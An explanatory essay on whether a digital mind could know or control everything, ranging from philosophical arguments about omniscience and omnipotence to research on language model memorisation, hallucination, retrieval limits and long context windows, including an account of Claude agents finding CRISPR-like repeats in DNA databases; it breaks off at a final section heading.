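# Could a digital mind know and control everything? The limits of information access, memory and simulation

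## What would it mean for a software mind to know or do everything?

A digital mind is a mind that runs as software on computer hardware. It may be an artificial intelligence or a copy of a particular human brain, and it may or may not be conscious. The *Digital People FAQ* on the blog Cold Takes introduces such copies with the example of video game designers who keep improving their simulation of a famous athlete until it does everything as he would, including joking with his virtual children and filing his virtual taxes. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) describes the minds of living creatures as a small part of a much larger range of minds that people could create with mature artificial intelligence.

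Much of today's AI consists of language models, programs that learn from very large bodies of text to predict what comes next. A language model stores what it has learned in adjustable numbers called parameters. Like all software, it consists of bits and operations. A bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question, stored as a 0 or a 1. An operation is one elementary step of a computation, such as adding two numbers. The blog Astral Codex Ten roughly estimates that a file that can simulate the mind of a nematode, a worm with a few hundred neurons, takes up a few hundred kilobytes, or a few million bits.

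A software mind might recall everything in its storage, search any database in moments and rewrite any world it simulates. Some writers describe such abilities in religious terms. Kuznetsov (2026), in *Divine Omniscience in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, writes that AI's "near-omniscient grasp of data" evokes attributes once reserved for gods, but denies that a machine could take God's place. How well such terms fit depends on what omniscience and omnipotence are, and on what knowledge and power the machine has. The example of a mind that holds every hospital record in a country, including all test results and discharge letters, will help with both questions.

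### Omniscience

The word "omniscience" comes from the Latin for "all" and "knowledge". Many philosophers think that only a divine being could be omniscient, although the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Omniscience and Divine Foreknowledge* notes that followers of Jainism believe some humans can be. On the usual definition, given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Omniscience*, a being is omniscient if it knows every true proposition, where a proposition is something that can be true or false. The definition doesn't need to add that the being knows which propositions are false, because whenever a proposition is false, it is true that the proposition is false, and the being already knows every truth.

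The definition requires knowledge, which is more than storage. Most philosophers agree that nobody can know a falsehood, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge* explains. If a clerk enters the wrong blood group for a patient, the hospital mind stores the entry but does not know the patient's blood group.

Philosophers also distinguish occurrent knowledge, which the knower has in mind at the moment, from dispositional knowledge, which the knower has without thinking of it. Thomas Aquinas held that God sees all things at once, while others allow that some divine knowledge could be dispositional. A database entry that the hospital mind has never opened may not even count as dispositional knowledge, since it is more like a book its owner hasn't read.

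Some knowledge may also depend on who the knower is. In 1966 the philosopher Norman Kretzmann imagined Jones, a man in hospital with amnesia. Jones can know that he is in hospital without knowing that he is Jones, and he can read in a newspaper that Jones is in hospital without realising that he is the patient. Kretzmann concluded that nobody else can know what Jones knows when he thinks "I am in hospital", so no other being can know everything. One reply, set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that others can know that the sentence is true from Jones's standpoint, and that omniscience should require no more than this of anyone else. By that standard, neither God nor the hospital mind would need to be Jones to be omniscient.

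### Is there a set of all truths?

A more technical difficulty concerns the word "all". In *Logic and Limits of Knowledge and Truth* (1988), the philosopher Patrick Grim used a theorem of the mathematician Georg Cantor to argue that omniscience is impossible. *A neglected response to the Grim result* (Beall, 2000) restates the argument in a few lines, as follows.

1. Suppose that there is a set T containing every truth.
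2. Consider all the subsets of T, that is, all the collections that can be made by taking some truths from T, or none, or all of them.
3. Pick one truth and call it t. For each subset, either t belongs to it or t does not. Whichever is the case, that is a further truth, and a different one for each subset.
4. So there are at least as many truths as there are subsets of T.
5. Cantor proved that every set has more subsets than members. So there are more truths than T contains, which contradicts the first step.

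Cantor's theorem is easy to see for small sets. A set with three members, for example, has eight subsets. For infinite sets, the theorem needs a proof. Suppose we could pair the members of a set with its subsets and leave no subset out. Let D be the subset of all members that do not belong to the subset they are paired with. Some member d must be paired with D. If d belongs to D, then by the definition of D it does not, and if d does not belong to D, then it does. Both cases are contradictory, so no such pairing can exist.

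Grim inferred that there can be no omniscient being, because what such a being knew would make up a set of all truths. The philosopher Alvin Plantinga agreed that there is no such set but rejected the inference. In their exchange of letters, *Truth, Omniscience, and Cantorian Arguments* (Plantinga and Grim, 1993), he pointed out that it makes sense to say every proposition is either true or not true, even though a parallel argument rules out a set of all propositions. Knowing every truth doesn't require a set of truths either. Grim answered that logicians' only worked-out account of "every" relies on sets, and then rebuilt the argument with properties and relations in place of sets. Plantinga finally denied a premise of the new version, which guarantees that a property corresponding to D exists. He was surer that everything is identical with itself than he was of that premise, and Grim's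 argument, if it worked, would raise problems for both.

Lembke (2012), in *Grim, Omniscience, and Cantor's Theorem*, sides with Plantinga and adds that Grim's argument is self-referentially incoherent. Grim had anticipated a related objection, that he seems to be talking about all propositions in order to show that nobody can. He thought he could answer it by using quotation marks carefully. Plantinga's reply seems stronger to the extent that plain statements about everything are harder to give up than a contested principle about properties, but the dispute remains open.

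This matters much less for a digital mind. Steinhart, in *Supermachines and Superminds*, thinks it likely that every known artefact and organism, humans included, is a finite state machine, a device with a limited number of possible conditions. The contents of a finite machine certainly form a set. Cantor's reasoning still limits how much such a machine can write down, because an archive with n entries has 2ⁿ subsets. With only 300 entries, that is about 2 × 10⁹⁰ subsets, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe. No machine could write out even the trivial truths about which entries belong to which subsets, but it could answer any one such question by looking. A finite mind can therefore settle a truth it has never written down, which is enough for many purposes.

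### Omnipotence and the stone

René Descartes seems to have understood omnipotence as the power to bring about anything, including contradictions. Aquinas and Maimonides thought this incoherent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Omnipotence* defends their view by arguing that if an agent could make a shapeless cube, then a shapeless cube would be possible, which it is not. Most later discussion therefore takes omnipotence to be maximal power, meaning that a being is omnipotent if no being could have greater overall power.

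This bears on the best-known puzzle about omnipotence, the paradox of the stone. Can an omnipotent agent make a stone too heavy for it to move? Either way there is something the agent cannot do, since it cannot move the stone if the answer is yes and cannot make it if the answer is no. The usual reply is that omnipotence covers only what is logically possible. If an agent is omnipotent by nature, a stone it cannot move is as impossible as a shapeless cube, and being unable to make one is no lack of power. An agent that could lose its omnipotence has another way out, because it can make the stone, move it, and then give up its power so that it can no longer move the stone. Similarly, a software mind with full control of a file can edit it, then permanently revoke its own permission to edit it.

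According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, even a maximally powerful agent could not change the past. Nor could it cause somebody else's free choice, if free will requires that nothing outside a person causes that person's choices. An agent could also have infinitely many options without being omnipotent. For example, it might be able to put a feather in any of infinitely many positions but be unable to move a boulder.

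### Data, consequences and the world

A software mind would have bit-based omnipotence if it could set any digitally encoded state at will, and bit-based omniscience if it had access to everything that anyone has recorded digitally. Both would be extraordinary, but neither is the property that philosophers of religion discuss. Bit-based omniscience falls short of the philosophers' omniscience in two separate ways.

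The hospital mind can retrieve every entry. Suppose forty patients with the same rare cancer live along one river but attended nine different hospitals. No entry records the cluster, so the mind will not know of it until it compares the patients' addresses and diagnoses. The number of comparisons grows quickly with the number of patients, and ten million patients make about fifty trillion pairs. A mind that knew every consequence of what it knows would have logical omniscience. Aquinas denied that God reaches conclusions by deducing them from premises, while the philosopher George Mavrodes conjectured that all of God's knowledge is inferential. A machine has to compute a conclusion unless somebody has already stored it.

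Even a mind that had drawn every conclusion its records support would not know about an early tumour in a woman who had never seen a doctor. Two countries could have identical hospital records, with the woman ill in one and healthy in the other. A mind with only those records could not tell which country it was in, however long it computed. It might still estimate how many undiagnosed tumours there are.

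Holding all the data, knowing everything that follows from the data, and knowing every fact about the world are three different achievements. An argument that digital minds could achieve the first leaves open whether they could achieve the other two.

Power divides similarly. Cold Takes describes software as a domain where people are used to having a huge amount of control. Inside a simulation, that control can extend to everything there is, which is why the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares those who run simulations to gods. But if the hospital mind changed every diagnosis in the country to "cured", that would not make anyone recover. The change would affect patients only through the people and machines that act on the records, such as a doctor who read the false entry and stopped a treatment.

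In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's analysis, power requires opportunity as well as ability. A program's opportunities depend on electricity, access rights and whoever else can write to the same store. The encyclopedia's argument against two coexisting omnipotent agents is that if one tried to move a feather while the other tried to hold it still, they could not both succeed. The same is true of two minds that try to set one bit to different values.

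### Laplace's intellect

The standard picture of complete knowledge in a physical world comes from Laplace's *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities* (1814; English translation 1902). Laplace imagined an intelligence that knew all the forces in nature and the position of everything at one instant, and could analyse all these data. For such an intelligence, "nothing would be uncertain and the future, as the past, would be present".

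In this picture, there is no gap between the data a mind has, the consequences it works out and the world itself. The data cover every particle, the analysis derives every consequence, and Laplace assumed that each state of the universe fixes the next, so the mind knows all of the past and future. If any of these conditions fails, a gap returns. The hospital mind has only a tiny share of the data, and some of what it has is wrong.

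Laplace thought the human mind would keep approaching this vast intelligence but always remain "infinitely removed" from it. His example of success was astronomy, where Edmond Halley had predicted that a comet would return at the end of 1758 or the beginning of 1759. Laplace believed that a molecule of air follows a path as regular as a planet's orbit, and that the only difference between them is our ignorance. His essay is about probability, which he thought depended partly on our ignorance and partly on our knowledge. It is also unclear whether anything inside the universe could be such an intelligence, because David Wolpert proved in 2008 that no two computing devices can each completely predict the other.

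### What theologians make of the comparison

Reichel (2022), a theologian at Princeton Theological Seminary, argues in *Worldmaking knowledge* that digital knowledge resembles God's knowledge because both duplicate the world. Writing and money already create a second version of the world that people can operate on, and digital data do so more radically. An all-knowing God who held every true proposition in mind would have the perfect duplicate. Real data fall short because, in a phrase Reichel takes from the sociologist Armin Nassehi, they duplicate the world without containing it. Somebody has to decide what to measure, which categories to use and when a case starts to count. The patterns an analyst finds in the data may not be patterns in the world.

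The likeness is closest in prediction. The sixteenth-century Jesuit Luis de Molina credited God with "middle knowledge", the knowledge of what each person would freely choose in every possible situation, including situations that never arise. Data analysis does something comparable when it predicts what Peter will do from what people like him have done. Reichel's main case is a 2015 study of Facebook Likes by Youyou, Kosinski and Stillwell. Their computer model needed 10 Likes to judge a person's character better than a colleague did, 70 to do better than a friend or cohabitant, 150 for a family member and 300 for a spouse. Such a model can also be applied to people whose data were not used to build it. The hospital mind could likewise judge from other patients' data that a man with one short record is probably depressed, even if no doctor ever asked him. It can therefore infer a little beyond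 what its records contain, but only as probabilities.

The comparison starts to mislead here, because Molina's God knows Peter himself, across all the lives he might have led, while the model treats him as an instance of a statistical type. Reichel also objects to the idea that God's knowledge is a stock of propositions. Classical theologians such as Aquinas thought of it as immediate, with no description between God and the thing known, and some theologians see the division of human knowledge into separate facts as a sign of human limits. Reichel even suspects that the fairly recent definition of omniscience as knowledge of all true propositions owes something to the digital age. If so, people who find computers godlike may be comparing them with an idea of God that computing helped to shape.

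In much of the tradition, God's knowledge also brings the world into being, whereas a database describes a world that already exists. Data do alter that world, as when police patrol the districts a model picks out and so record more crime there. Reichel worries about such loops because they tie people to their past. In Christian ideas of grace and new creation, a person need not remain what is already known about them. Kuznetsov argues that treating AI's knowledge as divine would be idolatry, because it derives from human ingenuity and human data and lacks both consciousness and the benevolence of divine care. Whether digital minds in general lack consciousness is open to dispute, but the hospital mind's knowledge is derivative either way, because all its information first passed through a ward, a laboratory or a clerk.

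## What advantages would perfect recall and fast access to data give?

A digital mind that gets all its information second-hand could still know far more than any person. Sotala (2012), in *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds*, surveys the reasons to expect this for both AI systems and "uploads" (copied human brains). AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents* reproduces a similar list of ten advantages from Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). Several of these advantages directly concern knowledge.

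### Speed

Neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, while an ordinary microprocessor runs at about two billion cycles a second. The brain makes up for this by carrying out many operations at once, but in under a second it cannot perform much more than a hundred steps in sequence.

Serial speed is the rate at which a mind takes successive steps. It matters most when each step needs the result of the one before. Ten people can't follow a proof ten times faster by taking a page each, for example. Sotala points out that a mind only 10% faster than its rivals gains more than an extra month of thinking every year. Shulman and Bostrom think digital minds with humanlike abilities could run at least thousands of times faster than people, and perhaps millions, if they had enough hardware. At a thousand times human speed, a mind could do almost six weeks of thinking in an hour, so it could draw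 many more conclusions from its data before anybody needed an answer.

Parallel speed comes from taking many steps at the same time, and it has a well-known limit called Amdahl's law. If a computer can share out a fraction f of a task among n processors, the task goes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − f) + f/n).

Suppose the hospital mind reviews all its records. Reading them is 95% of the work and can be split among processors, but combining the results is the other 5% and can't be. With 1,000 processors, the review runs about 19.6 times faster than with one, and with a million, still slightly less than 20 times faster. Sotala also cites the computer scientist John Gustafson, who found that in practice the part of a problem that can be split grows as data are added, while the rest stays the same size. A mind with extra processors may therefore not answer a question much sooner, but it can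 consider far more records in the same time.

### Memory

People can hold only four or five items in working memory, the store for what they are currently thinking about. A doctor with forty test results has to go through them a few at a time. Bostrom expects digital minds to have much larger working memories, though he warns against comparing human working memory directly with a computer's memory chips. A larger working memory might let them grasp at a glance relationships that people have to work out laboriously. Sotala similarly argues that faster parallel processing could let a mind follow more trains of thought at once.

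The gap in long-term storage is even larger. Bostrom cites an estimate that an adult brain stores about a billion bits, or 125 megabytes, far less than a cheap smartphone held in 2014. People take in information so slowly that it isn't clear anyone ever fills their memory. A large store is useful mainly for keeping details that seem unimportant at first. If researchers discover a new disease, the hospital mind can check blood tests from thirty years ago for early signs of it, provided it recalls the tests accurately.

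Stored data also has to be close enough to search quickly. Nerve signals travel at most 120 metres a second, so a brain would have to be smaller than about 0.11 cubic metres for any two parts to exchange a message and a reply within a hundredth of a second. A machine using optical signals could be the size of a dwarf planet and still do this.

### Copying and sharing

Training a person to do productive work takes two or three decades. A copy of a digital mind can start as soon as there is hardware to run it, and it already knows everything the original knew. Copies could also share what they learn afterwards. Bostrom imagines a billion of them synchronising their databases every hour. But when a human doctor notices that a drug causes a rash, doctors elsewhere may not hear of it until somebody publishes a report.

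Sotala thinks copies would also misunderstand each other less than people do, because they share the same concepts, and that they could pass on whole skills as self-contained modules. But minds can swap memories only if they store them in a common format, and Bostrom doubts that the first copied brains would. Sotala says that nearly all the advantages in his survey, apart from those of hardware and copying, require minds that are easy enough to modify, and he leaves open how easy that will be.

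A person who reads 250 words a minute for eight hours every day would read 120,000 words a day, about 44 million a year and about 2.2 billion in fifty years. Digital readers that never stop would finish the same 2.2 billion words much sooner.

| Reader | Words a minute | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| One person, eight hours a day | 250 | 50 years |
| One digital mind at 1,000 times human speed | 250,000 | 6 days |
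| 10,000 copies at human speed | 2.5 million | 15 hours |
| 10,000 copies at 1,000 times human speed | 2.5 billion | 53 seconds |

With 10,000 copies, however, each reads only about 220,000 words, roughly the length of two novels. If forty different copies read the records of the forty cancer patients along the river, none will notice the cluster until they combine what they found, so most of the benefit comes from sharing their findings.

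Comparing a digital mind with a single reader also exaggerates its advantage. Ten thousand people can read 2.5 million words a minute too, and organisations exist partly to pool what their members know. Sotala cites James Bach's argument that corporations and universities are already intelligent agents more powerful than any individual, so AI would add to their power without changing its nature. Sotala replies that hiring can increase an organisation's parallel speed but never its serial speed, and that organisations become less efficient as they grow. This seems right, but it is still fairer to compare a population of copies with a hospital system or a scientific field, and the gap there is smaller than in the table.

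### From access to better decisions

The case for a large advantage can be set out as an argument with three premises.

1. Better recall and faster access give a mind more evidence.
2. More evidence gives it truer beliefs.
3. Truer beliefs lead to better decisions.

If all three hold, a mind with perfect recall and very fast access should decide much better than people do. Suppose 60% of patients with a certain infection have bacterium A and 40% have bacterium B, and each bacterium needs its own drug. A doctor who knows nothing else should give everyone the drug for A, which cures 60% of them. Suppose also that every patient has an old laboratory report somewhere that names the right bacterium nine times out of ten. A doctor who finds the reports and follows them cures 90%. Someone who weighs evidence correctly can't expect to do worse by having evidence that takes no resources to get, because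 they can always decide as they would have without it.

The first premise can fail even when a mind has unlimited access. Five databases that all contain the same laboratory report provide only one piece of evidence. Retrieval can also be unreliable. In *agents in biology*, Luebbert describes a test in which AI agents, including Claude and GPT, had to retrieve genetic sequences from NCBI Virus, a public database. Even the strongest models were not accurate enough to build a reliable dataset. Their accuracy rose to nearly 100% when Luebbert's team gave them a conventional retrieval program that returns the same records every time for the same request. This suggests that the problem is fixable, but also that a mind connected to a database may still fail to retrieve its contents accurately.

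The second premise matters most and most needs testing. It requires that the records be accurate and that the mind draw the right conclusions from them. If the laboratory had mixed up its samples so that 60% of its reports were wrong, a doctor who trusted them would cure only 40% of patients, fewer than one who never looked at them. On the other hand, Sotala gives a reason to think digital minds might gain more than people from the same evidence, if they lack two human habits. People often answer an easier question than the one they face, for instance by predicting a company's growth from its recent growth, and they find reasons for what they already wanted to believe.

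The third premise fails if beliefs improve too little to change the decision. Suppose the laboratory report is right only 55% of the time. Even when it indicates B, the patient is still slightly more likely to have A, so the doctor should give the drug for A regardless of the result. A good decision also depends on forecasting the consequences of each option and being able to carry out the best one. Better decisions might still not be enough to prevail over every rival.

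### Claims of near-omniscience

Some writers expect much more than a large advantage. In *ASI as the New God*, Uyar (2024) writes that artificial superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses the best human minds in almost every field, could draw on the whole internet, and on unpublished data from household appliances and industrial sensors if their owners allowed it. Brain implants might add real-time information from large numbers of people. Uyar calls the result "constructed omniscience", within the limits of human knowledge and technology.

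Uyar's main concern, however, is how people would see the system. Nobody checks a cheap calculator when it multiplies two five-digit numbers, and Uyar expects people to trust a superintelligence in the same way on every subject, including moral questions on which it has no special authority. Uyar therefore expects people to regard it as omniscient whether or not it is. Uyar also states that it could not have unlimited power and that nobody is infallible. The paper gives a reason to expect people to defer to such a machine, but little evidence about how much it would know.

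Computing and information keep getting cheaper. The forum post *Alignment as Translation* argues that as their prices approach zero, software would come to have a "perfect, microscopically-detailed model of the real world". It could answer any question about that model, and its predictions would be almost perfect apart from quantum noise. This would be true even of software without general intelligence. Such software would be much like Laplace's intellect, except that cheap sensors would supply the data that Laplace assumed.

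A reader objected in the comments that a finite computer can't contain a fine-grained model of the whole universe, since representing one atom takes more than one atom. The reader added that low prices wouldn't make unlimited computing free, because a planet-sized computer would use up scarce resources and be extremely expensive. The author replied that the claim was only about what software approaches. The author compared this to e^(−x), which never reaches zero but gets arbitrarily close as x grows, and said the cost of computing had fallen similarly, halving about every eighteen months. The reader answered that this can continue only until something runs out.

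The objection seems decisive against the literal claim. However cheap each unit of computing becomes, a model of every atom would need more units than the world contains. Cheap sensors and computing could still let software model selected parts of the world in much more detail than anybody can now. They might, for example, find an early tumour in a woman who has never seen a doctor.

The post also describes a problem that even a perfect model would not solve. A list of the positions of all the atoms in a forest contains no entry for "tree", so somebody has to specify which arrangements of atoms count as trees. The post treats this translation between human concepts and the machine's model as the central problem of alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people want. One commenter doubted that an AI would work at such a low level, since people use concepts at many levels at once.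 The author agreed that systems with limited data and computing power would often use many levels too, but saw no guarantee that their concepts would match ours.

### A search through DNA databases

A recent case shows what fast access to real data can do. Public databases hold billions of gene sequences from seawater, soil and other habitats, and biologists know the functions of only a fraction of them. Ordinary software can sort these sequences by features chosen in advance, but it misses oddities nobody thought to specify. Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues explain in *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays* that surveys therefore end with experts inspecting the results, which takes too long for databases that double every four years.

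Yoon and colleagues at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, tried giving the inspection to Claude. They asked it to search a database of 1.9 billion protein clusters for new systems built around reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* (Constantin, 2026) describes the run, which lasted 21.5 hours without human input and took 949 agent sessions. For each task, one agent planned and did the work while another reviewed it. The agents collected about 200,000 clusters of enzymes and sent 19 reports to the scientists.

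Altogether, the agents processed 215.6 million tokens, the short pieces a model divides text into. At three-quarters of a word per token, that is about 160 million words, which would take someone reading eight hours a day almost four years. The comparison is rough because DNA is not prose and the tokens can include text the agents wrote.

An agent made the discovery during a side investigation. While reading raw DNA next to an unusual enzyme, it wrote that it could see a repeating pattern "by eye". It counted the repeats, compared them with known systems and searched the scientific literature. The arrangement resembles CRISPR, a bacterial system that biologists have adapted for editing genes. Laboratory tests at Anthropic then showed that the repeats produce a set of distinct short RNA molecules. The team does not know what the system does and has not shown that the enzyme is active.

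Diario TI's *Anthropic usa agentes de Claude para hallar un patrón biológico inédito* notes that a 2021 article in the *Journal of Virology* had already described parts of the system, namely such an enzyme and the stretch of DNA beside it, in a virus called MarsHill. Claude's contribution was to recognise the repeats and connect them with the enzyme and a neighbouring gene.

Days after the announcement, Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said that his team had been studying the same systems for four years. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports that Mestre first came across the enzymes in 2022 and that the team had identified the repeats more than a year before Anthropic's announcement. The team had published none of this, but Mestre had shared drafts of a dissertation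 and a manuscript with Claude while using it for writing and other tasks. Anthropic replied that it knew of no earlier publication on the system, that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations and that its biologists had no access to them.

How much people guided the search is also uncertain. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) reports "only high-level direction from our scientists", but those scientists gave the agents five example enzymes and have not described their exact prompts. In Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, Mestre says he can't show that Anthropic took his work, and thinks it more plausible that prior knowledge and human direction played a larger part than the company suggests. Ilya Finkelstein, a molecular bioscientist at the University of Texas at Austin, points out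 that four of the paper's six authors are senior molecular biologists.

Yoon and colleagues report that the session transcripts show Claude recognising the pattern in the DNA itself, and that they traced this to signals inside the model that respond to repeated DNA. The agent therefore probably did see the repeats, but this evidence doesn't show how much human knowledge went into choosing where to look. If people gave it substantial guidance, 21 hours understates the work behind the result.

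In either case, the repeats were already in the databases, but someone or something had to look at the right stretch of DNA to find them. Anthropic says such an analysis can take an experienced scientist weeks or months. Fast access therefore helped to find a pattern in the stored data, but learning what the system does inside a virus will take laboratory experiments. Gustavo Sudre, a professor at King's College London, told the reporters that most of the work lies between an "interesting pattern" and "useful knowledge".

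The agent's literature search could not have found the Copenhagen team's work either, because the team had not published it. The drafts had appeared in conversations with Claude, but if Anthropic's account is right, the agents had no more access to them than any other reader.

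## How much can an artificial mind store, and does it recall it accurately?

An AI agent that searches a DNA database uses information from three places. Its parameters hold what it learned in training. Its context window holds the text it is working on, such as its instructions, the stretch of DNA it is reading and its own notes. Everything else is in external stores, such as databases and published papers, until a program finds the relevant documents and copies them into the context window, a process called retrieval. A digital mind built like today's language models would depend on the same three places, which differ in capacity, speed and the errors they cause.

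### Parameters

A language model can use its parameters quickly because it runs its input through them for every token it produces, without a search. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) measured how much parameters can hold by training small models on random strings. Random strings contain no patterns, so a model can predict one better than chance only if it has stored something about that string.

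Morris and colleagues trained models on strings of 64 tokens, each picked at random from a vocabulary of 2,048. Since 2,048 is 2¹¹, each token carries 11 bits and each string 704. If a string can be encoded in 300 bits with the help of a trained model, the model must have memorised the other 404. The total memorised across all the strings grew as more strings were added, then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. This is a lower bound, because training doesn't always find the best values for the parameters. The models stored each parameter as a 16-bit number, and using 32 bits raised the average capacity only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter.

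The models in this experiment had at most 20 million parameters. If much larger models also memorise about 3.6 bits per parameter, one with a trillion parameters could memorise about 450 gigabytes, which would fit on a laptop. Morris and colleagues put the training text of one eight-billion-parameter model at about 7 terabytes, more than fifteen times as much, and that text was only a small part of what people have recorded. That model could memorise about one bit for every 520 tokens it read.

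Other tests give lower figures. *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (2026) describes experiments by Allen-Zhu and Li in which models stored 2 bits per parameter after seeing each fact 1,000 times in training, but only 1 bit after seeing it 100 times. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports about 0.8 bits for models that had to memorise random labels. On these figures, a trillion parameters would hold between 100 and 450 gigabytes. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an estimate that a model of about that size could memorise every fact in Wikidata, a large public database, if it saw each one 100 times.

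Repetition therefore matters as well as size. A model will probably store Einstein's birthday if it appears thousands of times in the training data, but it may not store someone's blood group that appears only once.

### Why language models state falsehoods

In May 2025, researchers asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of one of them, Adam Kalai, and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different wrong dates. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) explains such errors in terms of the two stages of training.

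In the first stage of training, a model learns to imitate a large body of text, and the result is called a base model. Birthdays follow no pattern, so if the text never mentions someone's birthday, the model cannot work it out. But it has learned that people usually answer questions about birthdays with a date, so it produces one, even though 364 of the 365 possible dates are wrong.

How often this happens depends on how many facts the text leaves out. Kalai and colleagues estimate this with a method that goes back to Alan Turing. If 20 of the last 100 birds a birdwatcher saw were the only ones of their species, there is about a 20% chance that the next bird will be of a species she hasn't seen. Similarly, if 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear exactly once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthday questions wrong. The model may well remember the birthdays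 it read once, but they indicate how many others it never read.

For N training examples, Kalai and colleagues prove that, with a probability of at least 99%,

error rate ≥ s − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ.

Here s is the share of examples whose fact appears only once, and m is the number of possible wrong answers. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration, roughly the gap between how often the model gives confident answers and how often such answers occur in its training text. With s = 0.2, m = 364 and 100 million examples, the two middle terms come to about 0.02, so the error rate is at least 18% minus δ.

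A model can escape this bound by saying "I don't know" more often than its training text does, which makes δ large. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program could answer questions from a list, reply "I don't know" to everything else, and never invent anything. They conclude that such falsehoods are inevitable only for base models.

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" argues that falsehoods survive the second stage of training because developers optimise models for tests that reward guessing. Nine of the ten popular tests it examined gave no credit for either a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance, so even a guess with a 1% chance of being right was worth making. The paper proposes telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above some threshold t, and deducting t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer. With a threshold of 90%, the penalty is 9 points. A model that is 80% sure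 would then expect to score 0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1 by answering, so it should admit that it doesn't know, which scores 0. A model that is 95% sure would expect to score 0.5 and should answer.

### Retrieval

The hospital mind doesn't need to memorise anyone's blood group if it can look it up. An external store can be as large as its owner can afford, within physical limits, and a search by patient number is fast and exact. Finding documents by their meaning is harder, for example when someone asks about a "heart attack" and the term in the record is "myocardial infarction".

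Many search systems use embeddings for this. A program turns each document into a point with a fixed number of coordinates, placing documents with similar meanings close together. It also turns the question into a point and returns the documents that match it best. Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025) prove in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval* that such a system can't return every possible set of documents if the number of coordinates, d, is too small. Suppose that for any k of the n documents, some question gives all k a better score than the rest, by at least 2γ. The proof is as follows.

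1. Each set of k documents needs a question of its own, and every question is a point at distance 1 from the centre of the space.
2. Because of the required gap, any two of these points are at least 2γ apart. Balls of radius γ around them therefore don't overlap.
3. All the small balls fit inside one large ball of radius 1 + γ.
4. In d dimensions, the volume of a ball grows with the d-th power of its radius. The large ball therefore has room for at most ((1 + γ)/γ)ᵈ small ones, and there can be no more sets than that.

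With γ = 0.1, which is roughly typical, each extra coordinate allows at most 11 times as many sets. A system that could return any 100 of ten million patients would need at least 521 coordinates. To return any 1,000, it would need at least 4,257, slightly more than the largest embeddings in research use. In practice, systems need more coordinates than these minimums. The theorem requires only 4 coordinates to return any pair from 100 documents, but when Weller and colleagues let a computer place the points freely, it needed more than 18.

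One test used 50,000 short documents about what various people like, with questions such as "who likes apples?" Each question had two correct documents. The leading embedding models of 2025 struggled to include even 20% of the correct documents among their first 100 results. In a version with only 46 documents, the best model placed fewer than 60% of the correct ones in its top two results.

The theorem alone doesn't explain these failures, because freely placed points solved the small version with 12 coordinates and the real models had many more. The failures also don't extend to every kind of search, since a keyword search came close to a perfect score on the large version. However, its score on the small version fell by almost 90% when Weller and colleagues replaced the words with synonyms. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a language model, read all 46 documents at once and answered all 1,000 questions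 correctly. A mind could therefore use a quick search to find candidates and then read them carefully, but it would miss any document that the search failed to return.

### Context windows

A model's context window limits how much it can read at once. *You don't need long context* (Belcak, Muralidharan and colleagues, 2026) lists models with windows from 200,000 to slightly over a million tokens. A million tokens is about 750,000 words, more than *War and Peace*. If the hospital mind had a thousand words on each of ten million patients, its records would fill more than 13,000 windows of that size. Long windows are also slower and more expensive. For three models that Belcak and colleagues measured, producing a token cost 3.6 to 7 times as much with a 256,000-token window as with a 16,000-token one.

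Models also tend to make more mistakes as the window fills. *ATLAS* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 models on tasks such as finding passages, adding up information from a whole text and understanding code. When the maximum text length rose from 128,000 tokens to a million, overall scores fell by an average of 24.3%. Claude Opus 4.6 lost 8.5%, while a version of GLM-4.7 lost 60.5%. The losses also depended on the task. GPT-5.2's score for finding passages fell from 88 to 47, but it still scored 98 at learning from examples in the window. Each score averages the results for all lengths up to the maximum, so performance on the longest texts was worse than these figures suggest.

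Longer texts can also lead a model to invent more. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) reports that the median model's accuracy fell by 10.4 percentage points when the documents grew from 32,000 to 128,000 tokens. When asked about things the documents never mentioned, one model, GLM 4.5 Air, made up answers to 3.4% of the questions with the shorter documents and 12.4% with the longer ones. The position of the evidence matters too. In *General Decision Models* (2026), all three models tested made the least use of evidence near the middle of the window, even in texts of 16,000 tokens or fewer.

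Length may matter less for some newer models. *GraphNIAH* (2026) reports that Gemini 3.8 Flash answered 71% of questions correctly at 200,000 tokens and 60% at 922,000, while GPT-5.6 Luna stayed between 38% and 44%. Neither change was statistically significant. Both models made many mistakes at every length, which suggests that question difficulty was a larger problem than length. Similarly, in *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (2026), several leading models did well on easy questions about long texts but much worse on harder ones.

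An agent can work around a small context window by taking notes. Belcak and colleagues repeatedly condensed an agent's work history and found that leading models lost little or no accuracy. In *MEMENTO* (2026), an agent that could continue from its notes after its window filled up scored 8.3 percentage points higher than when limited to a single window. An earlier version of the agent, which ran out of space in 40.4% of its attempts, gained 12.2 points. But notes help only if they preserve the useful findings, and the agent has to decide what to keep before it knows what it will need.

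### Would perfect recall improve thought?

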